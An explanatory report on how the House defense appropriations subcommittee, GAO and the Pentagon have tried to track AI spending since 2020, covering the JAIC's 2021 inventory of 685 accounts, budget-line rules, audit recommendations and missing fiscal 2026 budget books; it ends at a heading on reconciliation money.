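# House Defense Appropriations Oversight of How the Pentagon Accounts for AI Spending

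## How Congress tracks Pentagon money and why AI is hard to find in it

The House Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense drafts the House version of the annual bill that pays for most of the US military. The bill divides money among research projects, purchases such as ships and aircraft, and broad accounts for running the armed forces, but it has no single line for artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2020 Congress has tried to find out how much the Pentagon spends on AI by ordering a list of AI projects, sending in auditors and asking for more detailed budget documents. The total is hard to find partly because of how Congress tracks defense money in general.

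In each chamber, an armed services committee sets policy and authorizes programs, while an Appropriations Committee, whose members are called appropriators, decides how much money agencies may spend. Each Appropriations Committee has 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The defense subcommittees cover the military services, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the defense agencies and intelligence activities. Other subcommittees handle military construction and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work, so the defense bill doesn't include all of the country's defense spending.

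### From request to law

The fiscal 2021 bill is a useful example because an order for a list of AI projects came with it. A fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. On February 10, 2020, President Trump sent Congress a budget request, $690.2 billion of which fell within the defense bill (McGarry, *FY2021 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2021). The Pentagon supports such a request with justification books, which explain each item in detail. The subcommittee reads them, questions Pentagon leaders at hearings and takes suggestions from other House members.

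The subcommittee approved its draft by voice vote on July 8, and the full committee approved the bill 30 to 22 on July 14. The House passed it 217 to 197 on July 31 as part of a larger package. The House version provided $686.7 billion, about $3.5 billion less than the President requested.

The Senate committee never formally took up a bill of its own that year. Its chair, Richard Shelby, published a draft in November to move the negotiations along. By then the fiscal year had begun, and the Pentagon was operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly holds spending at the previous year's level. Congress needed five of these resolutions. On December 21, both chambers passed a version of the defense bill with $688.1 billion, almost exactly the figure in Shelby's draft, and Trump signed it on December 27. The fiscal 2026 bill took longer and became law on February 3, 2026,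 four months into the fiscal year (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Small changes in the total can hide large changes to individual programs. The Pentagon requested 79 F-35 fighters for fiscal 2021. House and Senate appropriators added $1.13 billion for 12 more of the Air Force version and $518 million for five more of the aircraft carrier version, according to the joint explanatory statement, which explains their final agreement.

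### What binds the Pentagon and what it obeys by custom

The text of the act is law and sets the amount in each account. Report language, the written directions in the committee report that accompanies a bill, has weaker standing because the two chambers do not vote on the report and the President does not sign it. *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne 2023) explains that Congress still expects agencies to comply. It cites the political scientist Richard Fenno, who observed in 1966 that agencies were supposed to take committee reports almost as seriously as the law itself. Agencies have some reason to comply, since a department that ignores the subcommittee has to ask it for money again the following year.

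Courts may not enforce an instruction that appears only in an explanatory statement. In 2013 Congress gave the FBI money for a review connected with the September 11 attacks, and an explanatory statement included an instruction to report the results to appropriators. Campaigners later sued over what the FBI had left out. In 2020 a federal court found that the act funded a review but created no duty to report on it.

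Congress can make a direction legally binding by writing it into an appropriations act or referring to it there. The defense appropriations act does this for some of the money that appropriators add to the President's request. The fiscal 2026 joint explanatory statement, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published, cites section 8006 of the act, which governs how the Pentagon must treat the increases in the project tables and restricts moving the money elsewhere.

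A direction in the House report at first has only the House committee's authority. The joint explanatory statement has the authority of both chambers' appropriators, and Aherne describes it as usually the best evidence of what Congress intended. If the statement does not address a House direction, that direction may well still apply. For fiscal 2021, appropriators wrote in the statement on the *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2021* that language in the House report had the same weight as their own unless they specifically addressed the point and said otherwise. A request from the House subcommittee could therefore become a joint request even if the statement did not repeat it.

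Much of the subcommittee's oversight consists of such directions. Appropriators ask for reports and briefings by a set date, and they tell the Pentagon how to lay out its budget documents. They also ask for spend plans, which show how an agency will divide a sum among programs. Sometimes the plan is due before the agency can commit the money. For fiscal 2021, Congress added $300.5 million for military readiness and told the Pentagon to submit a detailed plan at least 30 days before committing any of it, which gave either Appropriations Committee time to object. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan*, which covers a far larger sum, divides reconciliation money (mandatory funding that Congress passed outside the annual bill) by section of the law and by line item.

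The subcommittee can also ask questions in person. Between February and June 2025, it held six oversight hearings and seven classified sessions, according to the House Appropriations Committee's report on the House bill, *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025).

### How finely Congress sees the money

Congress controls procurement and research spending by budget line. A budget line is the most specific item in the Pentagon's P-1 table for procurement or its R-1 table for research and development. Once Congress has funded a line, the Pentagon can move only a limited amount into or out of it without approval. The limit for fiscal 2026 in the House report was $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever was less. The Pentagon would therefore need approval to move more than $10 million into or out of a $50 million research line, or more than $15 million for a $500 million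 line. The limit applies to the year's combined transfers, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by making several smaller moves.

Operation and maintenance accounts work differently. They pay for running the military, including many software, service and office costs. Appropriators define the basic unit of control for this money as the whole account, such as all operation and maintenance for the Army. The House Appropriations Committee recommended $283.3 billion for operation and maintenance in fiscal 2026, about a third of its bill, and later gave the final figure as $294.4 billion.

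Congress can see some detail within those accounts because the Pentagon must supply a table, the O-1, that splits each one into groups and sub-groups of activity. The $15 million limit on transfers applies there too. But the groups are organized by kind of activity, so a subscription to an AI service would be one of many expenses in its group.

A budget line also doesn't guarantee a clear view of what it pays for. The fiscal 2021 request included $1.58 billion for modernizing the F-35 through continuing upgrades, including new software. Appropriators complained that the supporting exhibits could not be traced to the funds requested or to the spending data the Pentagon had supplied during their review. They drew up a new project structure in consultation with the program office and told the office to use it from then on. They did not mention AI in this complaint, but it concerned new capabilities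 inside an existing weapon, and a lot of military AI is also built into existing weapons.

### Why AI escapes the system

The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 to speed up the use of AI across the department. The center first built AI tools itself, then moved toward giving other offices technical help, contracting support and advice. In February 2022 the Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO) took over its role and also became responsible for data and digital services. Before then, Congress had ordered a list of the Pentagon's AI projects, and the JAIC was responsible for compiling it. In April 2021 the center told Congress that AI was hard to track because it is a capability inside other systems and rarely a separate system with its own budget. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office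 (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

Pentagon offices also disagreed about what to count as AI. The department's 2018 AI strategy describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, and by March 2020 a steering group had approved that definition for the whole department. Congress then put a different definition into law for fiscal 2021, based on systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, but the Pentagon kept its own. Neither definition is precise enough for a budget analyst to determine which programs to count. For example, a program that picks out patterns in radar signals might qualify under the 2018 definition whether it uses a modern neural network or much older statistics. When GAO surveyed 39 organizations across the department, it found no consistent definition in use and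 no consistent method for identifying, tracking or reporting AI activities.

The lack of a budget line makes both problems worse, because nobody has to settle them to submit a budget. The Pentagon can create lines for a technology that runs through many programs, and it has done so for cyber activities. The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2022) requires offices to budget for cyber work in separate research projects, procurement lines, and operation and maintenance groups, and to explain it all in a single justification book. The rule cites the House subcommittee's report language for fiscal 2019 as the reason for the separate lines. In June 2025 the House committee asked for a similar justification volume for Golden Dome, the planned missile defense shield, with a table tracing the money across the department's programs.

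The regulation requires less for AI. It covers the information technology budget, a separate presentation of technology spending that the Pentagon prepares for Congress. Since January 2022, it has required offices to register each AI project individually and tag it as AI. Stand-alone AI projects go into an AI category. When AI is part of a larger piece of software, such as a business system, its cost goes into that software's category.

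AI inside a weapon can be left out of this budget entirely. The regulation exempts technology embedded in weapon systems, and in most other programs outside command, control and communications, on the grounds that it is "not readily identifiable in the budget." This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the exemption removes one of the few times anyone would have to identify it. The Pentagon's chief information officer has the final say over what offices report. The budget also excludes certain highly sensitive programs and national intelligence funds.

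The weapon exemption appears in nearly the same words in the Department of Defense's *DoD Financial Management Regulation* (2006), so it is not a response to AI, which few people would then have thought of as a budget question. In July 2026 the department still listed the January 2022 chapter as current. Congress sees the weapon itself on its own procurement or research line, but the technology budget does not show how much of that line pays for AI.

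### An invented example

In a made-up example, the Air Force requests $2 billion in one year for an aircraft program, including $50 million for AI software that recognizes targets.

An official who counts every program that contains AI would report $2 billion, while one who follows the exemption for weapon systems would report nothing. An official who counts only the software would report $50 million, if someone had separated its cost from that of the rest of the aircraft. Separating the two takes some judgment, because the cameras, onboard computer and test flights serve both the software and the aircraft.

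Each answer would be defensible, and Congress would be paying for the same aircraft in every case. If the office counted only the software one year and the whole program the next, reported AI spending would rise by $1.95 billion even though the Air Force had bought no additional AI.

### The requests for fiscal 2021 and 2022

The Pentagon's real figures are open to the same doubt. According to GAO, the Pentagon requested $841 million for AI in fiscal 2021 and $874 million in fiscal 2022, the latter as part of a $14.7 billion request for science and technology. A JAIC official told the auditors that the two AI requests covered the center's operating budget and some other money for buying or developing AI, but did not reflect the Pentagon's total AI investments.

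The JAIC's budget was $278.2 million in fiscal 2021, up from $89 million two years earlier. This suggests that one central office accounted for about a third of the $841 million request, though comparing a budget with a request is imprecise. That would leave roughly $563 million for all the other AI work in the figure, across the military services and defense agencies. GAO wrote that the department was investing "billions of dollars" to bring AI into its operations.

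The $33 million increase between the two years may reflect more planned AI work, or Pentagon offices may have labeled more of their existing work as AI. The subcommittee had no budget line for AI to check against.

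## 2020–2022: Congress orders a list of AI projects and auditors test it

The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded in a report dated June 29, 2020 that the JAIC needed a better way to track AI projects. The inspector general wrote that the center had to establish a baseline to "maintain awareness of the types and number of AI projects," as quoted in C4ISRNET's *Congress wants an inventory of all AI projects at the Pentagon* (2020). The inspector general also recommended a standard definition of AI, which the center would review at least once a year, and a process to account accurately for AI projects.

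The Pentagon's chief information officer, who oversaw the JAIC at the time, replied that the office already required the military services to report AI projects through a budget process. Later that year, Congress ordered an inventory that provided a rough test of that answer.

### The House request and the final order

The House acted first, on July 16, 2020, when its Committee on Appropriations directed the JAIC's director to list "all significant artificial intelligence activities" within 60 days of the bill drafted by the subcommittee becoming law. The directive appeared in *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2021* (2020), the committee's report on the bill. For each activity, the committee wanted five years of funding requests, the account and line number the money came from, the partners involved and the organization that would eventually use the technology.

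Committee members wrote that they were acting because AI projects had spread across the whole department and they were concerned that nobody was coordinating them properly. They did not complain in that passage about how the Pentagon reported AI money, though they did complain about how it reported money for 5G telecommunications research, for which they wanted more detail and ordered quarterly briefings.

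In the introduction to the same report, members complained much more angrily about the defense budget as a whole, rather than AI specifically. They wrote that the Pentagon was delivering more of its reports late and had become less open with Congress as its budget grew. They also condemned its decision in February 2020 to take $3.8 billion that Congress had provided for military equipment and put it toward a wall on the southern border.

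In December, House and Senate appropriators agreed on a final order in their joint explanatory statement, the U.S. Congress's *Division C*. They kept the House's concern about coordination but doubled the deadline to 120 days. They also dropped the word "significant," so the inventory had to cover all AI activities. The act became law on December 27, which made the list due on April 26, 2021. It had to include:

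- each program's appropriation, project and line number
- its current funding and its funding in the future years defense program, the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan
- any academic or industry partners
- any planned transition partners, meaning the organizations that would take over the technology once it was ready.

Appropriators did not ask for a department-wide total, although readers could have calculated one by adding up the funding figures. They also did not define AI or explain what to do when it was only one part of a larger program. They wrote the order as if each AI program had its own line number and funding figure, but many did not.

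### How the center built the list

The JAIC started work in January 2021 and sent its inventory to Congress in April. Pentagon offices had listed AI activities before, but the center told Congress that its new method was better and repeatable. The inventory carries a marking that restricts its release, so the public details come from two GAO audits, one of AI in weapon systems in February 2022 and a broader one in March. The Pentagon considered parts of the method too sensitive to publish.

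The center searched the Pentagon's unclassified research and procurement budget documents and used information on AI projects that offices already supplied for the information technology budget. It then sorted what it found into three categories: core AI, AI-enabled and AI-enabling. The idea for these categories came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. GAO had to leave out the definitions. Judging by their names, the categories seem to separate AI itself, systems that use AI, and the data and computing power that AI needs, but offices may have drawn the boundaries differently.

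The finished list had 685 project and line-item accounts that included AI-related work. Only 135 of them, about a fifth, came from the fiscal 2021 information technology budget. If this was the budget process the chief information officer meant in 2020, it had missed the other 550. The exemption for technology inside weapons probably explains part of the gap.

GAO's February audit breaks the list down by service and by type of money:

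| Part of the Pentagon | Research and development | Procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other defense organizations | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| Total | 602 | 83 | 685 |

About 88 percent of the entries came from research budgets. This fits officials' statements to the auditors that most of the military's AI was still in development. But the center had searched only research and procurement documents, so the figure does not show how much AI the military was already running with operation and maintenance money.

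The Army had nearly three times as many entries as the Air Force and Space Force combined, but it didn't necessarily spend more on AI. A service that divides its research into many small projects would have more entries than one that pays for the same work through a few large ones.

GAO also compared the project titles with the Pentagon's list of 88 major weapon systems and found clear matches for 17, including the MQ-9 drone and the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle. Most of the 685 entries had no link to a specific weapon, although the military could eventually use some of the technology in several weapons. A comparison of titles would miss AI work that appeared under another name, so 17 is probably an undercount.

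### What the list left out

JAIC officials told Congress that the inventory was incomplete. It did not cover classified work or anything funded through operation and maintenance, because the center needed machine-readable budget documents and the Pentagon had not fully converted the justification documents for these activities. Officials expected to find more projects in the operation and maintenance accounts but could not estimate how many.

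The JAIC compiled the list, and its own operating budget was among the missing items. Congress provided $137 million for the center's operations in fiscal 2021, according to C4ISRNET, so the list may have left out about half of the center's $278.2 million budget for that year.

The inventory had no dollar total because the budget documents do not separate the cost of AI from the rest of a program, the official in charge of the inventory told GAO. The center could identify a budget line that included AI work, but not how much of the line's funding went to that work.

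Money for a single AI project could be scattered across programs, as it was for the Army's Scarlet Dragon, which used AI to recognize targets for airborne operations. An Army official told GAO that about 70 percent of its funding came from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone video, and the other 30 percent from an Army program called Tactical Radio Application Extension. Few people looking for target recognition in the budget would think to check a radio program, and those who did would still need to know how much of its money went to Scarlet Dragon.

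The center also could not identify which projects were related or addressed similar problems. This was a serious weakness, because appropriators had ordered the inventory out of concern about coordination. The center also had incomplete information about partners and planned to collect more in a second phase. It planned to meet the remaining congressional requirements by August 2022, about 16 months after the original deadline.

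Despite these gaps, officials told GAO in July 2021 that they had closed or resolved the inspector general's recommendations on AI governance, including one to develop a process to account accurately for AI projects.

### What the auditors found

Appropriators ordered the inventory, but the armed services committees requested the audits. The Senate committee asked for the one on weapon systems, and the House committee asked for the broader one in its report on the fiscal 2021 defense policy bill. GAO also addressed the broader audit to the leaders of both chambers' defense appropriations subcommittees, so the House subcommittee had the findings.

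That audit ran from September 2020 to February 2022, and GAO published it on March 30. The auditors reviewed laws, strategies and the inventory, and interviewed officials across the department. They also surveyed 61 people at 39 organizations, mainly about how the organizations worked together on AI, and 54 replied.

The respondents disagreed over what counts as AI. Half used Congress's definition, and only 24 percent used the one in the Pentagon's own 2018 strategy. Another 13 percent took theirs from a different strategy or guidance document, and 9 percent had a definition specific to their organization. GAO collected these answers between June and October 2021, after the JAIC had delivered its list.

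The auditors then assessed nine AI strategies and plans from across the department. They looked for ten features that a complete strategy should have, such as clear goals, measures of progress and an account of the risks. Two analysts scored each document, and a third settled any differences without knowing who had given which score.

All nine documents set out goals. Five partly described the resources and investments needed to reach them, and four did not describe them at all. For GAO, a full description would include the cost of carrying out the plan and the sources and types of money, staff and technology required.

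One explanation, from a JAIC official, was that the department had not yet determined the resources when it issued its 2018 strategy. An official from the chief information officer's office said that senior groups that set funding priorities may have addressed the question elsewhere. The Pentagon had also told the services to write their own additions to the 2018 strategy but had not told them to include costs. Appropriators therefore could not use the strategies to fill in the figures missing from the inventory.

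### The plan for a better inventory

The JAIC was already working on a database to improve the list. The database, called the AI Inventory Portfolio Analytics Tool, would run on Advana, a data system that the Pentagon comptroller's office managed. Staff would use a web form to collect information from offices across the department. The center planned to add classified work, operation and maintenance activities, and funding data, and to keep refining the tool for two to three years. It eventually wanted to produce an accurate estimate of overall AI spending each year.

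GAO found that the planning was inadequate for this goal. The contractor team's October 2021 roadmap for the tool did not cover everything the center needed to fix. It gave delivery dates but not how long each task would take, and it ended with the second phase in December 2021. The JAIC official leading the project warned that Congress could still have incomplete information after that phase.

The auditors made seven recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. Two called for more complete AI strategies and a regular schedule for reviewing them. Four others covered measures of progress, common terminology, clear responsibilities for each office, and a plan for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building AI.

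GAO's remaining recommendation was that the new CDAO and the JAIC's director work with the Pentagon comptroller's office to write a roadmap for the entire inventory effort. The roadmap was to set out all the requirements, activities and milestones involved in preparing the inventory and the department's AI budget data. GAO also wanted it to follow the best practices for an integrated master schedule, which covers all the work by government staff and contractors from start to finish and links related tasks so that a change to one automatically updates the dates of the others.

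The Pentagon said it would develop plans to carry out this recommendation once the CDAO was fully operational. GAO did not call for a separate budget line for AI or a rule on how to divide a program's cost between AI and everything else. A good roadmap could help the Pentagon add the missing documents to its database, but officials would still need a way to estimate how much of each program's money paid for AI.

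### How useful the list was to appropriators

The inventory was most useful to House subcommittee members for deciding which accounts to ask about. It listed hundreds of accounts that contained AI but did not appear as AI in the information technology budget. A member could look up one of those accounts in the justification books and ask the program's manager how much of the money was for AI. Staff could do the same for a group of programs before a hearing.

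The inventory was much less useful for deciding how much to spend. It could not show whether the Pentagon's AI spending was rising or which service spent the most. The budget documents behind it often did not describe what the AI was for, so the center could not divide the projects between combat and support work such as logistics. GAO judged the data reliable enough for two fairly narrow uses, showing how the projects were spread across research and procurement and identifying the major weapons they were tied to.

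The count of 685 understates the Pentagon's total AI work because some accounts are missing, and it is not a count of separate AI systems. Some of the included accounts paid for larger programs in which AI was one component, and the AI-enabling category may have included work that supported AI without using it.

Appropriators could be much more precise when an AI program had its own budget line. For fiscal 2021, the Pentagon requested $250.1 million for Project Maven. In the same joint explanatory statement that ordered the inventory, appropriators cut the request by $20 million, citing "excess growth." They could do this without an inventory because they could see the request and compare it with earlier funding. They could also have used their project tables to cut funding for the AI software inside an aircraft program, but they would first have needed to know what the software cost, which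 the inventory did not show.

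## 2022–2025: What the Pentagon did about the gaps

The JAIC had promised Congress a fuller version of its April 2021 inventory and planned to meet the remaining requirements by August 2022. No public record shows that Congress received the fuller inventory or a dollar total for AI. Officials' later statements suggest that they had not finished the work, though the Pentagon could have sent a second inventory privately, since the first carried a marking that restricted its release.

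### What happened to the database

By October 2021, at least 20,000 staff in 42 defense organizations were using Advana, the platform for the JAIC's new inventory tool, according to GAO. The center wanted the tool to capture spending on individual contracts with companies and universities. It also planned to let offices across the department use the tool to manage their own AI projects.

In February 2022, six months before the deadline, the Pentagon merged the JAIC, the Advana office and two other digital teams under the new CDAO. The people compiling the inventory now worked for the same organization as the people running the platform, which should have made the job easier.

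Two years later, the Pentagon still could not readily produce a breakdown of its AI spending. Comptroller Mike McCord told reporters in March 2024 that the spending was "a little hard to put your arms around" because AI was in so many places (C4ISRNET, 2024). He promised an accurate inventory as soon as possible. The JAIC had given Congress much the same explanation three years earlier.

About two years after the JAIC's deadline, the Pentagon was still working out how to count AI spending. In a 2024 evaluation of the CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy, the DoD Inspector General reported that the CDAO and the chief information officer were developing "a new AI accounting database" to define and track AI spending across the department. The inspector general mentioned the database only briefly, as an example of how the two offices were trying to sort out overlapping budgets, and did not explain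 whether it would replace the Advana tool or build on it.

By February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases, meaning specific situations in which it uses AI, CDAO officials told GAO. This figure cannot be compared with the 685 accounts in the 2021 inventory, because one account could pay for several use cases and one use case could draw on several accounts. It also doesn't show how much the department spends on them. Other federal agencies must submit inventories of their AI use cases, but the Defense Department is exempt, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI.

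### Why GAO closed the roadmap recommendation

GAO has closed six of the seven recommendations it made in March 2022, including the one for a roadmap to a complete inventory. CDAO officials first told GAO that they would have a roadmap by the end of 2022. After the White House issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, its Office of Management and Budget separately asked the Pentagon for a plan to capture its AI investments. The Pentagon's reply included a high-level roadmap with the length of each task and estimated completion dates, and GAO decided that this met the intent of its recommendation.

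The decision makes sense because GAO had asked only for a plan. The Pentagon's reply also gave the task lengths missing from the contractor's 2021 roadmap.

But GAO did not publish the completion dates or report that the Pentagon had met them. It had confirmed only that there was a plan to collect the spending data. A member of Congress who saw "Closed – Implemented" next to the recommendation could easily assume that the data existed.

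GAO also closed the recommendation on the Joint Common Foundation, the shared platform for building AI. The Pentagon had merged key parts of the platform into Advana and given GAO a roadmap in January 2023. By September 2025 it had stopped supporting the platform and told GAO that other tools were meeting the same needs.

GAO also closed its recommendation for more complete AI strategies after the Pentagon published a new strategy in November 2023. GAO accepted the new strategy because it included the four principles of GAO's framework for accountable AI (data, governance, performance and monitoring), which overlap with the features of a complete strategy. In explaining its decision, GAO did not mention whether the new strategy included costs, which had been a gap in the earlier ones.

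### The memo on common terms

The CDAO responded to the recommendation on terminology with a memo on September 1, 2023, that adopted the intelligence community's vocabulary for data management. Officials told GAO that they would take their AI terms from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary on trustworthy AI. GAO closed the recommendation.

Shared terms could help two offices describe the same system the same way, but GAO's account of the memo does not mention a rule for how much of a program's cost to count as AI spending.

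The Pentagon also hadn't fully settled its AI vocabulary. In 2024 the CDAO told the inspector general that a future policy would contain the key AI terms, and the inspector general kept a recommendation open until the office published it. GAO found that Pentagon workforce plans still used inconsistent terms after the memo, such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent" for groups that included AI workers.

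### The recommendation that stayed open

GAO's remaining recommendation was that the Pentagon define each office's responsibilities in joint AI work. In GAO's 2021 survey, respondents from 20 organizations had complained that unclear roles made collaboration harder.

The deputy secretary of defense had ordered a charter for the CDAO by June 1, 2022, but the office didn't issue one until November 2024. Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination required and a shortage of policy staff. In the meantime, the CDAO and the chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant and worried that their responsibilities overlapped. The inspector general found more than 60 policies and other official documents still assigned to the four organizations that had merged into the CDAO. The draft charter and its companion policy would have canceled or absorbed only six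 of them.

In addition to the charter, the CDAO planned a directive on the roles of the military services and other defense organizations, but it had not published one by August 2025. That month, the Pentagon moved the CDAO under the official in charge of research and engineering and ordered an update to the nine-month-old charter.

In October 2026, GAO recommended that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce. Those recommendations were still open as of May 2026, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), from the website Bot Mutiny. The delay matters for the budget because a department-wide total for AI spending depends on every office knowing what to report and to whom.

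### The totals the Pentagon published

The Pentagon kept publishing an AI figure with its budget requests while it worked on the inventory. Roll Call's *Pentagon's priority on AI spending could shield it from cuts* (2024) gives $1.1 billion for fiscal 2023 and $1.8 billion for fiscal 2024. The Department of Defense's *FY2025 Budget Request*, a set of briefing slides, also gives $1.8 billion for fiscal 2025.

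| Fiscal year | AI request | Published description |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | AI-related efforts |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | Delivering and adopting AI and machine learning, workforce development, and data management and modernization across the department |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | The same as for fiscal 2024 |

The descriptions are too broad to show which programs the Pentagon counted. Data management, for example, could include a database that no AI system uses. When DefenseScoop asked what the $1.8 billion covered, officials could not immediately confirm or list all the programs, according to *Why the Pentagon didn't request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024).

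The AI figure's place in the budget also changed. The fiscal 2022 AI request was part of the science and technology request. The fiscal 2025 slides list AI separately from science and technology, with both under a $143.2 billion heading for research and development. They do not show whether the two items overlap or whether the AI figure includes any operation and maintenance money.

The Pentagon's AI request grew by more than 60 percent between fiscal 2023 and 2024. Without a list of programs for each year, appropriators could not tell whether a wider definition of AI explained part of the increase. Officials told DefenseScoop that the request then stayed flat because a 2023 law had capped defense spending, and that AI was still a top priority.

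The totals were also requests, which can differ from what the Pentagon spends. In February 2024, almost five months into the fiscal year, Congress had not passed a full-year defense bill. Craig Martell, who led the CDAO, told reporters that officials had to "cannibalize some things" to keep other work going.

The market research firm Deltek counts differently, by searching the Pentagon's research and procurement requests for keywords and adding up the programs it finds. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* puts AI-related programs at $20.9 billion for fiscal 2025, nearly 12 times the Pentagon's figure. That total probably includes a lot of spending on parts of those programs that don't involve AI.

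Deltek's fiscal 2025 total was also $2.4 billion lower than the amount Congress had approved for fiscal 2023, while the Pentagon's AI request rose by $700 million over the same period. Deltek's comparison is imperfect because it sets a request against approved funding. Even so, a subcommittee member could have argued that AI spending was rising or falling, depending on which source they cited.

The Pentagon also included AI in its separate technology budget, along with cloud computing, cybersecurity and general information technology. That budget was $58.5 billion for fiscal 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *FY 2024 Budget Overview*. Even this much larger figure could leave out some military AI because of the exemption for technology inside weapons.

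### What the House committee asked for

In June 2023 the House Appropriations Committee asked for clearer budget documents on several other subjects, and its most detailed request concerned the Space Force. The committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023) directed the Air Force secretary, who oversees the Space Force, to prepare an extra exhibit that grouped existing budget lines by mission, such as missile warning or satellite communications. The exhibit had to include each mission's goals, a detailed justification, the personnel required and all the programs involved. The committee asked for a draft plan by September 1, 2023, and the finished exhibit with the fiscal 2025 request.

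Committee members wrote that this approach might show more accurately what a mission costs. They chose the Space Force for the trial because it is smaller than the other services.

The committee also wanted better budget documents from Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace. The command had recently gained more control over its budget and was requesting $2.84 billion across operation and maintenance, procurement and research. The committee told the commander to consult both chambers' Appropriations Committees on new budget materials, which were also due with the fiscal 2025 request.

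AI did not get an equivalent display. The House report has headings for these two requests and for new exhibits on civilian pay and contractors, but none for an AI exhibit. The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024) has headings for the CDAO's activities and the Space Force's mission budget, but also has none for an AI display.

The amount of money doesn't explain the difference, since Cyber Command's request was only about $1 billion larger than the published AI total. But an AI exhibit would have been harder to produce, because dozens of offices would have had to estimate how much of each budget line to count as AI. Cyber Command has one commander who can answer for its budget, and the Space Force could assign each of its existing budget lines to a mission. The committee could still have asked for a simpler exhibit listing the lines that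 contained AI and each office's estimate of the AI share.

Members had recently accused the Pentagon of presenting routine work, such as utility upgrades, as spending on climate risk, and had recommended cutting $714.8 million. The same kind of labeling could inflate a total for AI spending.

The committee did ask about AI as a way to save money. It recommended cutting almost $1.1 billion from the civilian workforce, partly because it believed automation and AI could replace manual work. It also ordered a report, due within 120 days of the bill becoming law, with goals and measures for adopting these technologies, a forecast of the personnel savings, and any resources the Pentagon needed for this. The list of resources might have revealed some of the costs. Elsewhere, members wrote that they could not tell whether the Pentagon was properly staffing or funding a group of innovation offices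 that included the CDAO.

Members' strongest complaint about reporting concerned the defense budget as a whole. They called it "inexcusable" that the Pentagon had not submitted several reports required by earlier acts, and they recommended cutting $1 million from the defense secretary's immediate office. The December 2020 statement that ordered the AI inventory had also required one of the missing reports, which was supposed to propose ways to strengthen the offices that answer appropriators' questions about the budget.

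### Counting the people

The cost of AI also includes paying the people who build, buy and run it. In December 2023, GAO reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. The House Armed Services Committee had requested that audit.

The Pentagon had defined AI work roles, which are sets of tasks that require particular skills, and had identified some occupations that involve AI work, such as computer scientist. But it had not put anyone in charge of adding those roles to its personnel databases or set a timeline for adding them. Budget analysts therefore couldn't look up the department's AI workers and add up their pay.

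This could leave a large gap in an AI total. Civilian pay across the department exceeded $101 billion in fiscal 2022, according to the House committee. As an illustration, if 1 percent of that went to people working on AI, the cost would be about $1 billion, more than half of the Pentagon's AI request for fiscal 2024. The published total included "workforce development," but that could mean training and recruitment rather than salaries.

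The House committee requested an exhibit that would put civilian pay in one place, because it was scattered through the justification books for different accounts. The exhibit would have helped only a little, since it would have covered all civilian workers and someone would still have had to pick out those who worked on AI. The exhibit on contractors would have had the same limitation.

The Pentagon partly agreed with GAO's three workforce recommendations. In August 2024 it planned to add the AI roles to its databases by September 2026 but told GAO it needed more money to carry out that recommendation in full. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. Once the roles are in the databases, the Pentagon will still need to estimate how much time each person spends on AI, because a computer scientist might spend one day a week on an AI project and the other four on ordinary software.

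## 2025–2026: Larger AI requests, late documents and money outside the annual bill

In June 2025 the subcommittee wrote its fiscal 2026 bill without most of the documents it normally uses to examine programs, including AI programs. The White House had published only a short budget outline in May. The outline proposed a 13 percent increase in defense spending and counted on $113 billion from a reconciliation bill that Congress had not yet passed.

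### The missing budget books

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appeared before the subcommittee on June 10, a few hours before members approved their $831.5 billion bill. The chair, California Republican Ken Calvert, told Hegseth that members could hardly do their job without the justification books and asked him to press the White House budget office for them. Betty McCollum of Minnesota, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the outline a "very rough draft" and blamed the administration for an incomplete bill. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the full committee, was somewhat more forgiving because the administration was new but agreed that members needed more information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *HAC-D advances $831.5 billion defense bill after pressing Hegseth* (2025).

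Hegseth replied with a few figures from a $961.6 billion request, including $25 billion for Golden Dome and $47 billion for shipbuilding, and said the Pentagon could provide more detail. None of the figures ExchangeMonitor reported was for AI, and they probably combined annual and reconciliation money. McCollum pointed out that the subcommittee controlled only the annual money and had no breakdown between the two.

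In its report on the bill, the House Appropriations Committee wrote that the lack of a full budget proposal and detailed justification material had "hampered" its search for savings. Members could not compare the request with current figures on how programs were spending their existing money. The committee went ahead so that Congress could pass the bill on time, but Congress missed the deadline.

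The administration released its full request in late June, but some of the books were still missing when Calvert and McCollum presented the bill to the House Rules Committee in July. Calvert told the committee he had drafted the bill under "unprecedented circumstances," and McCollum called the missing books "a huge problem." The technology news site MeriTalk reported that only the Army had published a full set. The Navy had published part of its material and the Air Force only an overview.

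Both members were complaining about the defense budget as a whole, but the delay also made AI work harder to find, because the budget tables give a line's title and amount, while the books describe the work. The Navy had 215 of the 685 accounts in the 2021 AI inventory, so with some Navy books missing, anyone relying on the public documents could have missed a good deal of AI work.

### The $156.2 billion in reconciliation money

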